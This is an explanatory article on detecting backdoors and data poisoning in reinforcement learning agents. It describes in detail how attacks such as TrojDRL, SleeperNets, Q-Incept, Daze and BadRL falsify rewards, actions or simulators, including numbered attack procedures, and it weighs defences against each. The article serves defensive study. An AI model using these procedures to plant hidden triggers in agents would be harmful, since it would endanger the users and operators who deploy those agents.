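# Detecting backdoors and data poisoning in reinforcement learning agents

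## What a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent is, and where a defender can look

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robots, and controllers for vehicles and radio networks. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in the agent. The agent does its job until a signal chosen by the attacker, the trigger, appears, and then it acts as the attacker wants. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means tampering with the observations, actions or rewards that the agent learns from. Some papers call a backdoor a "trojan".

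Much of the danger comes from using agents that someone else trained. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Plan2Cleanse* that practitioners increasingly take pre-trained agents from vendors or public repositories, because training takes a great deal of data and tuning. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) gave what they believed to be the first demonstration of a backdoor planted during the training of such an agent, using six Atari games, including Breakout. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and loses a life when the ball gets past. Their backdoored agent plays well, but it stops returning the ball when a patch of three by three pixels appears in the top left corner of the screen.

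### How an agent learns

At each time step $t$, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state $s_t$, chooses an action $a_t$, and gets a numerical reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state. In Breakout, the observation is a short stack of recent screen images, the agent has four actions, and reward comes from breaking bricks. Many papers use "state" and "observation" interchangeably, but the difference matters for backdoors. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, follow earlier work in assuming that a patch alters only what the agent perceives. The ball and the paddle stay where they were, and the next state depends on the real current state.

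The policy, written $\pi$, is the function that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training aims at a high discounted return,

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 0.82 of an immediate one. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows $\pi$. A companion function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, gives the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. When the ball is dropping far from the paddle, the value is low even though the agent has not yet lost anything.

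Many training methods estimate value with a second neural network and use the estimate to work out how much better an action did than the policy's average in that state. They then make the better actions more likely. An attacker can exploit this step by attaching a high reward to one particular action whenever the patch is on the screen. Ordinary training will then make that action likely when the patch appears.

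When an agent learns online, its actions determine which data it gets next. The training program holds recent trajectories (recorded sequences of observations, actions and rewards) in a buffer and discards them after use. Kiourti and colleagues trained their agents on 80 million states, which a defender could inspect afterwards only if somebody had saved them. In offline learning, the agent learns from a stored dataset collected earlier. An attacker then needs only to alter some of the stored trajectories, but the defender can still examine the dataset. *COPA*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, addresses this kind of attack.

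### The formal definition

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, define a backdoored policy $\pi^{bd}$ by two approximate equalities:

$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)).$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary observation, $f_\delta$ is the operation that inserts the trigger $\delta$, $\pi^{cl}$ is a clean policy and $\pi^{tar}$ is the behaviour that the attacker wants. On ordinary inputs the backdoored policy acts much like a clean one, and on triggered inputs it acts much like the attacker's. For a patch on a screen the insertion is simple:

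$$f_\delta(x) = (1-m)\circ x + m \circ \Delta.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 at the pixels to overwrite and 0 elsewhere, $\Delta$ holds the new pixel values, and $\circ$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In the Breakout attack, the mask is 1 on nine pixels of the latest frame. In two-player games, the trigger can be a series of moves by the opponent instead of a patch. *PolicyGuard* (2026) covers both kinds of trigger by writing the backdoored policy as a switch between one policy that tries to win and another that tries to lose.

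Researchers differ in how they measure whether a backdoored agent behaves like a clean one. Yu and colleagues compare action probabilities, while Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, compare values. Their attacker wants the target action to be as probable as possible in triggered states, and wants the difference in value between the backdoored and clean policies, $|V^{\pi^{bd}}(s) - V^{\pi^{cl}}(s)|$, to be as small as possible in ordinary states. Matching values is a weaker requirement than matching action probabilities, because two Breakout players can move the paddle quite differently and score the same. An attacker who matches only values may therefore leave differences in the action probabilities, the kind of difference that Yu and colleagues' detector relies on.

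Kiourti and colleagues also require that a normally trained agent do about equally well with and without the trigger. Otherwise, a patch large enough to hide the ball would count as a trigger, even though any player would lose if they couldn't see the ball.

### What a backdoor is not

Some poisoning damages the agent's policy everywhere rather than planting a backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues point out in *BadRL* that these attacks are easier to notice than backdoors because they produce abnormal behaviour in ordinary testing. Rathbun and colleagues describe a related family of attacks, called "policy replacement", in which the attacker alters rewards or actions so that the agent learns a different policy. These attacks use no trigger and don't require the attacker to change the agent's observations.

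Adversarial inputs, or evasion attacks, don't require tampering with training. The attacker takes a finished agent, which may be clean, and computes a small disturbance of its observation that leads to a bad action. Rathbun and colleagues point out that the attacker must do this computation while the agent is running, and must often repeat it because noise that works on one observation often fails on the next. A patch that triggers a backdoor works repeatedly with no further computation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, treats evasion and backdoor attacks separately. For predictive AI, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, according to the OECD's summary.

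A defender has more trouble than an attacker in telling a backdoor from an ordinary adversarial input. A defender who searches a suspect policy for inputs that make it fail may find an adversarial input that nobody planted, and then has to decide whether it is a backdoor.

### Why a performance test misses it

Running an agent in its environment and measuring its average return is the natural check, but it doesn't expose a backdoored agent, because the attacker trained the agent to pass. Kiourti and colleagues picked random moments in Breakout games and counted how many states went by before the agent lost a life. Their normal agent lasted 613 states on average, and three agents with different backdoors lasted 660, 621 and 741. The standard deviations were between 364 and 549, so these differences are no reason to suspect any of the backdoored agents.

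With the patch on the screen, the same three agents lost a life after 24, 26 and 20 states. The normal agent, shown the same patch, lasted 723 states. About 20 states pass between hits of the ball in Breakout, so the backdoored agents were missing more or less the next ball. A tester would see this only by showing them the patch, and would have no reason to do that without knowing about it.

Some backdoor attacks noticeably reduce an agent's normal performance. Rathbun and colleagues compared their own attack with versions of two earlier ones. In Breakout, all three induced the target action in at least 99.3% of triggered states, while the agents kept 100%, 97.7% and 84.4% of the return of an unpoisoned agent. In a car-racing game, one of the earlier attacks left the agent with only 26.6% of the normal return, which any tester would have rejected. The comparison puts the older attacks at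 a slight disadvantage, since Rathbun and colleagues ran them without some of their original capabilities. Still, the results suggest that performance tests can catch backdoors that severely reduce normal performance. They probably would not catch the agent that kept 84.4%, because that score looks low only beside a clean agent trained for the same game, which a buyer is unlikely to have.

Reading the program does not help much either. *BACKDOORL* (2021) assumes the user can recognise suspicious program structure but cannot find a backdoor in a neural network's parameters. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that users of pre-trained agents mostly check performance and rarely examine the architecture.

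### Where to look, and what it takes

A defender can look in the training data, in the finished policy, or at the agent while it runs. The options depend mainly on what the defender can access.

To screen the training data, the defender needs the training record. Kiourti and colleagues describe a client who outsources training to a dishonest provider. This client receives only the network, so they have no training data to screen. Kiourti and colleagues also describe a client who runs the training themselves, but in an environment that an attacker has built or altered. That client can watch the training and keep the observations and rewards. Screening can stop a backdoor before any agent has learned it, but it does not protect against an attacker who edits the network's parameters after training.

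To examine a finished policy, a defender needs access to it and an environment to run it in. White-box access lets the defender read the network's parameters and internal activations, while black-box access only lets the defender supply inputs and observe outputs. *BIRD* assumes that the defender has the policy network, the value network, and a clean environment, meaning one the defender trusts to contain no trigger. It also assumes enough computing power to test or adjust a policy, but not to train a new one. *Plan2Cleanse* assumes much less access to the agent, with a defender who can query the policy but does not know its parameters or training data.

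Chen and colleagues compare *Plan2Cleanse* with eight other defences. Six of the nine need the model's parameters, and five need clean data. Only *Plan2Cleanse* and a method designed for supervised learning need neither. The comparison somewhat understates what *Plan2Cleanse* requires, because it doesn't record whether a defence needs a simulator, and *Plan2Cleanse* needs one to try out candidate triggers.

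A defender who watches the running agent does not have to guess the trigger, because the attacker will supply it. But the defender does need to know what normal operation looks like. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gets this from a small number of interactions with a clean environment. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a defence for programs that control mobile networks, treats the policy as a black box and by default collects 2,048 clean states, for example in a test cell before the program goes live.

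Other runtime methods need more access. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) uses the activity of individual neurons, which only a white-box defender can read. Yu and colleagues' detector needs the probability of every action at every step, so it can't work through an interface that returns only the chosen action.

The defender also has little time to act. In Breakout, an alarm is of little use unless it comes within the 20 or so states before the ball is lost, and something must then take over from the agent. For a self-driving car, *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* (Bentham's Gaze) proposes handing control to the human driver.

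### What differs from image classifiers

Researchers first developed many backdoor defences for image classifiers, and several of these rely on assumptions that fail for agents. A photograph of a stop sign has a correct label, but a Breakout frame with the ball in mid-air usually has no single correct action, since the paddle can start moving now or two steps later and still arrive in time. A defender therefore cannot look for wrongly labelled samples. Repairing an agent is also harder. Kiourti and colleagues considered a classifier defence that deletes suspicious samples and retrains on the rest, but found no clear way to retrain an agent. Training in the environment again might introduce new poison, and retraining the agent as a classifier would require correct labels that do not exist.

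The data are also correlated over time. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one run provide far less information than a thousand independent samples. The agent's actions also change what it observes later, whereas, as Cui and colleagues note, a classifier's answer to one image has no effect on the next image. A single triggered action can take an agent into a part of the game that it seldom visits. If it then behaves oddly, the cause may be the trigger or the unfamiliar surroundings.

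The harm from a backdoor may appear some time after the agent misbehaves. Cui and colleagues describe how one wrong action can lose little reward immediately but lead to a state from which the agent gets almost none. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) likewise reports that the reward drops noticeably only several steps after the losing behaviour begins. A defender who waits for the reward to fall will therefore be late, and one who traces a lost life back to its cause has to search the preceding steps. But long runs also give the defender more to examine, since an agent makes hundreds of decisions per run while a classifier gives one answer per image. Yu and colleagues average their suspicion score over a whole run so that small irregularities can add up.

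### How to read a detector's results

Most detectors compute a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Suppose a detector scores nine Breakout runs, and the defender sets the threshold at 5. The four runs in which the patch appeared score 9, 8, 6 and 3. The five clean runs score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector catches. It catches three of the four triggered runs, so recall is 75%. The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it wrongly flags, which is one of five, or 20%. Lowering the threshold catches more triggered runs but also flags more clean ones. At 2.5 the detector catches all four triggered runs but flags two clean ones, and at 7.5 it flags no clean runs but misses two of the triggered ones.

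AUROC summarizes the scores without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case (here, a triggered run) scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The nine runs make 20 such pairs (four times five), and the triggered run scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

In practice, a defender often has only clean runs from which to set the threshold. Yu and colleagues set theirs at the 95th percentile of the scores from clean runs. This fixes the false positive rate at about 5%, as long as later clean runs resemble the earlier ones, but recall remains unknown until someone tests the detector on real backdoors. Whether a 5% rate is tolerable also depends on whether it applies to policies or to time steps. A buyer who checks a few agents a year can tolerate false alarms on one clean policy in twenty,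 but in a game where a life lasts about 600 time steps, a false alarm on one step in twenty would mean about 30 per life.

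## What poisoning changes in the training record

An auditor can read the record of a training run as a table with an observation, an action and a reward in each row. An attacker can falsify any of these entries, or leave them all accurate and break the connection between an action and what happens next.

Actions need extra care because the action the policy chooses, the action the environment executes, and the action the buffer stores for the learning program can differ. All three match in ordinary training, but an auditor who has only the buffer cannot check that they did.

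The timing of the attack also matters. Rathbun and colleagues distinguish inner-loop attacks from outer-loop attacks. An inner-loop attacker tampers while the agent is playing and has to decide at each step without knowing how the episode will end. An outer-loop attacker waits for the episode to finish and edits the stored trajectory before the agent learns from it. If the environment writes a second copy of the record to a machine the attacker cannot reach, comparing the two copies row by row should expose any outer-loop edit. The comparison would not expose an attacker who controls the environment, because the false data would be in both copies.

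### TrojDRL: fixed rewards for the target action

TrojDRL, the attack by Kiourti and colleagues, works in the inner loop. The attacker pastes the patch into the latest screen image at regular intervals. In the strong version, the attacker also overrides the agent, forcing the target action in half of the patched states and some other action in the rest. The target action earns a reward of +1 and every other action earns −1. In the weak version, the attacker controls only the environment, so the agent chooses its own actions and the attacker sets the reward by the same rule. In the untargeted version, the attacker forces a random action in each patched state and always gives a reward of +1, so the agent learns to behave erratically.

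TrojDRL's targeted attack worked after Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. They tested TrojDRL on Breakout, Pong, Q*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber, and offer no proof that it works elsewhere.

The simplest check is a range test, which Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, define as flagging any reward below the minimum or above the maximum the environment can give. The defender needs only the recorded rewards and those two limits. Kiourti and colleagues anticipated a check like this. They scale rewards to between −1 and 1 and require the attacker to stay within the normal range.

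Whether a reward range test detects TrojDRL depends on the limits the defender sets. Breakout never deducts points, and Rathbun and colleagues give 0 to 1 as the reward range in standard Atari benchmarks. A lower limit of 0 would flag every penalty the attacker wrote, about 10,000 rows in the strong attack, while a lower limit of −1 would flag none of them.

The false +1 rewards would still pass. To find them, the defender has to recompute each reward from the game and notice that no brick broke. This requires a trusted copy of the reward function and the true game states, not only the images the agent saw. Kiourti and colleagues did not test this method.

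Comparing stored actions with executed ones does not expose TrojDRL. In the strong version, the environment executes the forced action, so the two match. The defender would need a log of the actions the policy chose before the attacker replaced them.

### SleeperNets: rewards that cancel the future

Rathbun and colleagues prove that no fixed reward gives the attacker both a reliable backdoor and normal behaviour in every environment. If the target action ruins a good position, a bonus of 1 may not make up for the later rewards that the agent loses. A larger bonus can disrupt the agent's normal behaviour. In one environment the paper constructs, the agent learns to take a slow route instead of a fast one, because the extra steps give it more chances to collect the attacker's bonus.

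Their own attack, SleeperNets, adjusts the reward to the situation. It is an outer-loop attack by someone who has broken into the training machine. After each episode, the attacker picks a random sample of rows, inserts the trigger into the stored observations, and estimates the value of the states involved by adding up the discounted rewards that followed. The stored actions stay as they were. In the basic form of the attack, the reward in a triggered row becomes

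$$r'_t = \mathbb{1}[a_t = a^+] - \gamma V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $a^+$ is the target action and the first term is 1 if the agent took it and 0 if not. When the agent evaluates its action, it adds the discounted value of the next state, $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$, to the reward. The two value terms cancel and leave 1 for the target action and 0 for anything else. The agent therefore learns that in a triggered state the consequences of its actions don't matter.

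This is effective, but it leaves conspicuous rewards behind. Take an environment whose clean rewards lie between −1 and 1, with a discount factor of 0.99, and suppose the next state is worth 20. If the agent took the target action, the attacker writes

$$1 - 0.99 \times 20 = -18.8,$$

and if it took another action, −19.8. Both values are far below the clean minimum of −1, so a range test flags them immediately. The target action looks better only because −18.8 is one more than −19.8.

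The row before the trigger also changes. Without a correction, the agent would learn to avoid states that lead to triggered ones, which now seem nearly worthless. The attacker prevents this by adding the state's discounted value without the trigger to the previous reward and subtracting its discounted value with the trigger. Suppose the previous reward was 0 and the state was worth 20 without the trigger but is worth 1 with it, because the agent always obeys the trigger. The previous reward then becomes $0 + 19.8 - 0.99 = 18.81$. An auditor would see a reward of 18.81 followed by one of −18.8, in an environment where rewards never exceed 1.

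The test can miss poisoned rows when the next state has a low value. With the same limits, the altered reward for the target action stays in range if that value is between 0 and about 2. The attacker can also shrink the value term by lowering a parameter, $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$, the triggered row receives a fixed bonus or penalty, as in TrojDRL. In Breakout, the attack still succeeded in 100% of triggered states at this setting, with a constant of only 1, but in car racing, success fell from 100% to about 22%. An attacker who hides the outliers this way may therefore lose the backdoor in harder tasks.

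For the full attack, Rathbun and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the poisoned problem always takes the target action in triggered states and remains optimal in ordinary ones. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the exact values, though in practice the attacker has to estimate them. Besides car racing, Breakout and Q*bert, they tested SleeperNets on highway merging, a simulated robot car and bitcoin trading, and it reached 100% success in all six. They acknowledge that a victim who scans for outlying rewards may detect the attack.

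They also describe an attacker who poisons only while the backdoor is not yet fully reliable, which reduced the poisoning rate in Breakout to 0.001%. The poisoned rows probably cluster in the earlier part of training, so a defender who kept only the last part of the record might have none of them.

The stored observations may also reveal an attack. Atari agents usually receive a stack of the last four frames, and consecutive stacks share three of them. The SleeperNets attacker draws a checkerboard on all four frames of a triggered stack, so the shared frames should no longer match their copies in the neighbouring rows. An auditor could find the mismatch without knowing what the trigger looks like. This would not work if the record stored each frame only once, or if the attacker changed the frame before stacking. The trigger for the robot car is suspicious because it makes the sensor readings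 show an obstacle on each of four sides, although the environment contains only one obstacle of that type.

### Inception attacks: accurate-looking rewards and false actions

Many training programs clip or rescale rewards to a narrow interval, which removes the large values that SleeperNets depends on. Rathbun and colleagues tested the effect by limiting each attack to the range of clean rewards it had seen so far. In highway merging, SleeperNets' success rate fell to 1.5%, from 100% in the earlier paper, even though the attacker could now poison 10% of the steps instead of 0.5%. In Q*bert it fell to 55.6%. In Breakout it still reached 100%, and TrojDRL reached 99.3%. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Breakout is easy to poison because a player can often stand still for several steps without penalty.

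Limits on the reward usually defeat the older attacks, as an example from the environment with rewards between −1 and 1 shows. Suppose that in some state the sensible action leads to a position worth 20 and the target action leads to one worth 15. The attacker can set the reward for the target action to at most 1, which makes that action worth $1 + 0.99 \times 15 = 15.85$. Even with the lowest reward, −1, the sensible action is worth $-1 + 0.99 \times 20 = 18.8$, so the agent will keep taking it when the trigger appears.

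An inception attacker avoids this by changing the stored action. The attacker finds a row in which the agent took the sensible action and did well, inserts the trigger, and replaces the action with the target action. The target action now appears to lead to the position worth 20. With a reward of 1, its apparent worth is $1 + 19.8 = 20.8$, which is more than 18.8. Both of the attacker's rewards, 1 and −1, are values the environment can produce, so every row passes the range test.

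The attack that Rathbun and colleagues built on this idea, Q-Incept, needs the same outer-loop access as SleeperNets. It proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker trains a separate network on the agent's clean experience to estimate how good each action was.
2. After an episode, the attacker selects rows to poison, favouring those where the agent's action was especially good or especially bad.
3. The attacker inserts the trigger in each selected row and, if the action was good, overwrites it with the target action.
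4. A row that now contains the target action gets the highest reward seen so far, and any other selected row gets the lowest. The attacker then adjusts the preceding reward, again within the limits.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that an idealised version of Q-Incept has the same two properties as SleeperNets in environments with a finite set of actions and with rewards kept in range. They tested Q-Incept in seven environments: Q*bert, Frogger, Pacman, Breakout, the robot car, highway merging, and a simulation of defending a computer network. It reached 100% success in the first five, 93.2% in network defence and 61.6% in highway merging. The highway merging result required poisoning 10% of all steps, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% in the first five environments. Highway merging gives only positive rewards, so the attacker cannot impose a real penalty, and Rathbun and colleagues speculate that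 the design of an environment might make backdoors harder to plant.

An auditor should look for the false actions. The attacker writes them after the episode has ended, so the agent never took them in the environment. A defender with an independent log of executed actions could compare it with the buffer and find every replacement. In Rathbun and colleagues' example, a car drives forward, but the buffer records a right turn. Without a log, the defender could set a trusted simulator to the stored state, apply the stored action, and check whether the car reaches the position recorded in the next row. This check works only when the real and false actions lead to visibly different states.

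Recomputing the rewards should also help. In Q*bert, a row with a reward of 1 passes the range test, but if nothing happened in the game at that moment, the correct reward is 0. Keeping altered rewards within the possible values therefore doesn't hide them from a defender who can work out the correct reward.

### Daze: a dishonest simulator and honest rewards

The attacks described so far require access to rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can neither see nor change them. This attacker writes and publishes a simulator. Many robotics simulators only take in actions and return states, and the user's own program calculates the rewards.

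In the Daze attack, the simulator occasionally returns an observation containing the trigger. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator does not advance. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again, having lost nothing. If the agent responds with any other action, it enters a "dazed" state. For the next several steps (eight in an Atari game, with the paper's settings), the simulator replaces the agent's choices with random actions and adds a distinctive disturbance to the observations. Random actions usually go badly, so the agent learns to take the target action whenever the trigger appears.

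All the rewards in the record are correct. The user's program calculated them from what happened in the simulator, so they will pass both the range test and a recomputation. The buffer also contains the actions that the agent chose. Comparing those with the executed actions would reveal which executed actions were random, but the only log of executed actions comes from the attacker's simulator.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under Daze takes the target action in every triggered state and remains optimal elsewhere, provided acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. They tested the attack on four Atari games, three simulated control tasks (Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher), and two robot tasks. It succeeded in 97.6% to 99.9% of triggered states in Atari and 92.3% to 98.5% in the other tasks. After training in simulation, the robot policies also misbehaved on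 real hardware. One robot normally waits for another to clear an intersection, but with a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging in view, it drove forward and hit the other robot.

Daze has to interfere often enough to leave traces. In Breakout, the simulator inserted the trigger in 0.3% of 15 million steps (about 45,000) and dazed the agent in another 0.19% (about 28,500). When the agent takes the target action after seeing the trigger, the game freezes for one step. An auditor could therefore look for consecutive observations that differ only in a small patch, with the ball in the same mid-air position. During a daze, the paddle's movements do not match the stored actions.

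Replaying the steps in a trusted simulator should expose those mismatches, but the defender needs more than the usual record. The simulator has to start from the complete state of the world, including speeds and positions that a camera image may not show, and follow the same physics closely enough to avoid false alarms. A defender who has such a simulator would normally train the agent in it, so replay makes most sense as a spot check, for example when the simulator is too slow for a full training run.

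Detection is harder in robotics, where developers often add random noise to observations and actions so that a policy will cope with the real world. This practice, called domain randomisation, means that unpoisoned steps also fail to match the agent's choices. Rathbun and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide triggers and dazed steps among these disturbances. The defender would have to show that the loss of control tends to follow one particular pattern and one particular set of actions. They expect this to be hard to do without many false alarms, and they know of no existing defence that applies directly. For now, they recommend using simulators whose code the defender can inspect, although inspection can miss things too.

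### How far the four checks go

The table compares what each check should find, assuming that the defender has trustworthy data for it.

| Attack | Reward range test | Recomputed rewards | Stored against executed actions | Replay of transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Only if the fixed reward leaves the range | Finds false rewards | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| SleeperNets | Finds most large changes | Finds false rewards | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
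| Q-Incept | Finds nothing | Finds false rewards | Finds replaced actions | Finds them if the outcomes differ |
| Daze | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds random actions, but only with an honest simulator log | Finds random actions, unless honest noise hides them |

Only the range test has any experimental support, and that support is limited to two examples. Rathbun and colleagues report that the test detects TrojDRL and SleeperNets in both with no false positives. One example is a small constructed environment, and the other is Q*bert, where poisoned rewards reached 6 and −5 against a normal range of 0 to 1. The test cannot produce false positives when its limits are correct, because no clean reward falls outside them. A defender who estimates the limits from past rewards could still get false positives, because a rare but legitimate large reward would set off an alarm.

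The other entries in the table follow from how the attacks work. None of the papers that introduced the attacks reports a recall or false positive rate for recomputed rewards, action comparison or replay. All three checks depend on data that the attacker could not alter, and an attacker who can edit the buffer on a training machine may well be able to edit a log there too.

### Why reward checks lost ground

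Reward checks became more effective and then less effective between 2019 and 2026. The original TrojDRL could already pass a range test with limits of −1 and 1. SleeperNets, five years later, was easier to catch because it used large rewards in order to work in any environment. Inception attacks removed the need for large rewards by falsifying the recorded actions. Daze then left rewards unchanged, so recomputing them would not expose the attack.

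A more recent paper, *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It assumes that the attacker can alter only camera images and cannot change the reward function. On a real wheeled robot, the attack succeeded in 83.5% of trials, against 34.5% for TrojDRL and 21.3% for SleeperNets in the team's own runs of those attacks. However, the method goes beyond data poisoning by adding a term to the training objective that steers the policy towards the target action when the trigger is present. An auditor would have to look for that term in the training code.

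Yu and colleagues examine action probabilities partly because they consider reward checks weak. They say that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active, and cite the work on inception attacks. That work shows only that poisoned rewards can look normal during training, not that a triggered agent keeps earning normal rewards afterwards. In the Breakout experiments with Q-Incept, the target action was to do nothing, and an agent that keeps doing nothing while the trigger is on the screen will eventually miss the ball, even if its training rewards looked normal.

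## Fixed and state-dependent triggers, and how the difference affects detection

Besides checking rewards, actions and transitions, a defender can look for the trigger itself, either in the stored observations or by testing the finished policy. This is easier when the trigger is the same in every poisoned frame, such as a white patch in one corner, because the defender can look for a single pattern. It is harder when the trigger changes from frame to frame or is an event that also happens in ordinary play.

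### Four kinds of trigger

A sample-agnostic trigger is one fixed pattern that works in any state. TrojDRL's patch is an example, since the same nine pixels take the same values wherever the ball is.

With a state-dependent trigger, the fixed pixel values $\Delta$ in the formula for inserting a patch become a function $\Delta(x)$ of the observation $x$. In Breakout, for example, an attacker's program could choose the patch's colours based on the ball's position. A patch copied from one frame into another would then usually fail to activate the backdoor.

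An in-distribution trigger is a pattern that the environment can produce without tampering. The term comes from *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021). In the paper's example, an agent must cross a grid to a green square without stepping in lava. The trigger is a short line of lava squares that meets the main river of lava to form a cross or a T.

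A sequential trigger spans several time steps. In *BACKDOORL*, two simulated robots compete, and one activates the other's backdoor by standing still for a while.

A trigger is either fixed or state-dependent, but both kinds can occur naturally or not, and can take one step or many. In *BACKDOORL*, for instance, the trigger is an opponent standing still. It is sequential because it takes a series of moves, and in-distribution because any opponent might make them.

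### Why averaging fails when the pattern varies

Suppose a defender has 100 poisoned frames and wants to know whether the attacker has brightened a certain pixel. The attacker has raised it by 0.2, and ordinary variation in the game gives it a standard deviation of 1, so the change is invisible in any single frame. Averaging 100 independent frames reduces the noise to a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ and leaves the shift as it was. The average is therefore

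$$\frac{0.2}{0.1} = 2$$

standard errors above its normal level.

If the attacker instead raises the pixel by 0.2 in some states and lowers it by 0.2 in others, equally often, the shifts cancel and their average tends to zero however many frames the defender collects. The defender could recover the 2 standard errors by reversing the negative shifts, but only the attacker knows which states have them.

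Even when shifts of plus or minus 0.2 cancel out on average, they raise the pixel's variance from 1 to 1.04. With 100 frames, the variance estimate has a standard error of about 0.14, too large to reveal an increase of 0.04. The defender would need about 5,000 frames for the increase to equal 2 standard errors.

Measuring correlations between pixels works better than comparing their averages. If the attacker moves all nine pixels of a patch up or down together, their values will be slightly more correlated than they otherwise would be. Averaged over the patch's 36 pixel pairs, the extra correlation is about 2.4 standard errors in the same 100 frames. A fixed shift on all nine pixels would have given 6 standard errors. Varying the sign of the shift therefore defeats a defender who compares averages, but only weakens the evidence for one who compares correlations.

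The example makes detection easier than it would be in practice. It assumes that the defender knows which frames the attacker poisoned and where on the screen to look. A defender who had to search a typical Atari input of 84 by 84 pixels would find about 320 pixels that differ from their expected values by at least 2 standard errors through chance alone. The example also assumes that pixels normally vary independently, but in a real game neighbouring pixels tend to change together.

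### BadRL: few strikes, in the states that matter

BadRL, the attack by Cui and colleagues, is meant to be hard to notice because the attacker interferes very rarely. The attacker first works out where interference does the most damage. The attack value of a state is the difference between what the best action is worth there and what the target action $a^\dagger$ is worth:

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, a^\dagger).$$

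Here $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy and $Q^*$ gives its expected returns. Suppose the target action in Breakout is to stay still when the paddle should move right. If the ball is far away, the paddle can catch up later, so moving right might be worth 10 and staying still 9.9. If the ball is about to land, moving right might still be worth 10 but staying still only 2. The attack values are 0.1 and 8, so the attacker would poison only the second state.

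The attacker doesn't need to know how the victim learns, but does need a simulator of the clean environment to estimate $Q^*$. During training, BadRL works as follows:

1. The attacker considers only states in which a particular action, such as moving right, is the best one.
2. The attacker computes the attack value and compares it with those of earlier states of this kind. If it is not among the highest few per cent, the attacker does nothing.
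3. Otherwise the attacker adds the trigger to the observation and, as in the strong version of TrojDRL, forces the target action about half of the time and another action the rest.
4. The bonus and penalty also follow TrojDRL, except that their size equals the smallest positive reward in the game instead of 1.

In deployment, the attacker again shows the trigger only in states with a high attack value.

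The attacker optimises the pattern using gradients, the directions in which training samples push the network's parameters. They start from a random pattern and adjust it so that the gradients from triggered samples share as much information as possible with those from clean samples. Cui and colleagues argue that ordinary training then reinforces the backdoor, whereas an agent would tend to forget a hand-made pattern between its rare appearances.

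BadRL tests its attack on four Atari games, with 150 test episodes for each. The attacker altered 0.003% of training steps in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in the other two.

| Game | Normal performance kept without trigger | Performance lost under attack | Triggered states with the target action | Share of steps triggered | Same success measure for TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.7% | 99.4% |
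| Breakout | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 0.5% | 26.8% |
| Q*bert | 93.9% | 75.9% | 100% | 1.0% | 35.3% |
| Space Invaders | 99.2% | 76.1% | 100% | 4.9% | 15.9% |

The comparison with TrojDRL is harsh, because Cui and colleagues gave it the same small amount of poison as their own attack, roughly a tenth of what the TrojDRL paper used. Even without that comparison, the Breakout result is striking. The agent lost 85% of its performance when the trigger appeared in about one frame in 200. A runtime detector that averages a suspicion score over a whole run, as BehaviorGuard does, would have very few triggered steps to raise that average.

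Another experiment separates the effect of the tuned pattern from the choice of states. With a hand-made pattern on high-value states in Breakout, the agent took the target action in 93.3% of triggered states when the attacker poisoned 0.03% of steps, but in only 4.0% at 0.003%. With the tuned pattern, it took the target action every time at both rates. When the attacker poisoned 0.3% of steps, even the agent with the tuned pattern kept only 23.6% of normal performance, a drop that a performance test would catch.

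### Is BadRL harder to detect?

Cui and colleagues claim that existing defences have difficulty finding BadRL's triggers, and they tested two. Neural Cleanse, a method from image classification that searches for a small pattern able to change a network's output, identified two places on the Breakout screen, but neither was the trigger's location. The other defence, by Bharti and colleagues, removes unusual parts of each observation before the agent sees it. With 32,768 clean samples to learn from, it left the attack's success rate at 100%.

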